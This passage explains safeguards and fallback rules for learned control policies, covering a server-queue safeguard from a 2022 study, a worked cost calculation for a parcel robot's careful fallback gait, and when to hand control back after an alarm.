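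One useful part of the system limited the effect of any single extreme error on the adapter. On one of the transformer datasets, isolated false readings increased error by 332% without this limit and by 15% with it. The limit worked much less well when false readings persisted. It needs no guarantee about false alarms, because limiting one update does little harm if the reading was correct.

A frozen policy has no adapter to destabilise, so this exact failure can't happen to it. But a monitor that keeps raising alarms could switch the policy off permanently or make the system alternate between the policy and its fallback.

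### When to switch to a fallback

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems* (Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed study of fallbacks in computer systems. In its main example, a policy manages requests to ten servers. If a server is slow to answer, the policy can send a copy of the request to another server and use whichever answer comes first. This shortens the longest waits but adds work. If the queues become so long that every request is late, the system copies all of them and the queues grow further.

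The safeguard is a simple rule that stops all copying when any queue exceeds 50 jobs and returns control to the policy when every queue is below three. Without the safeguard, waiting times could be ten times as long as the worst with it, and queues sometimes grew to tens of thousands of jobs.

None of these experiments used a live system. The servers were simulated, using request patterns that a large web company recorded on one day in 2018, and a video-streaming example used artificial network speeds. The safeguard also protected policies that were still learning, which make more mistakes than a tested, frozen policy. In a separate test, policies trained beforehand performed worse when the request pattern differed from the one in training, even between two fairly similar services.

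The safeguard works well partly because it measures the danger directly. A long queue is harmful whatever caused it, so the rule needs no reference data or statistical evidence. Pausing the copies also does little harm if the policy would have coped anyway. A similar safeguard for the parcel robot would trigger a controlled stop when its body tilts past a limit. A worn knee that slowly lowers returns has no such direct danger signal, so the decision has to rest on a less certain alarm.

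Suppose a healthy robot scores 100 points per trip, a degraded one scores 60, and the fallback, a slow, careful gait, scores 75 whether or not the robot is degraded. Switching to the fallback gains 15 points per trip if the alarm is right and loses 25 if it is wrong, so switching is worthwhile only if the alarm is at least 62.5% likely to be right. With a false alarm every five days and a real fault every two months, only about one alarm in 13 is right. An automatic switch would then be worthwhile only if the faulty robot averaged below −225 points per trip, for example because it might injure somebody. For a milder fault, it would be better for the operator to confirm the alarm before switching.

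The fallback's performance can also change. Replacing Maguro with the buffer rule would have increased stalls on Puffer but reduced them in Hoffman and colleagues' four locations, with some loss of picture quality. An operator should therefore test the fallback under the conditions likely to trigger it.

### When to switch back

After a switch, the monitor no longer receives data about the policy, so it can't measure whether the policy would now do well. The queue rule avoids this problem by returning control to the policy once the danger has passed. The large gap between its limits of 50 and three jobs prevents the constant switching that could occur around a single limit. Returning control suits a temporary surge in requests, but a worn knee doesn't recover, so the performance of a robot that went back to its normal gait every hour would degrade again each time.

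A false alarm's effect on performance depends largely on how long the fallback stays in control. If the robot has a false alarm after every five days of normal work and then uses the careful gait for a full day, it loses about four points per trip on average. If the fallback lasts only an hour, the loss is about 0.2 points.

One workable rule is to allow a quick return to the original policy after the first alarm, but require an inspection if another soon follows. The inspection could include a few trips with the original policy in an empty corridor. The operator should also count the switches to the safeguard, because average performance can stay acceptable even as the safeguard has to take over more and more often.

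Software faults are easier to reverse than wear in a robot's knee because the previous version of the software usually still exists. Anthropic couldn't reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as a precaution. It could act on weak evidence because the earlier code had already served users.
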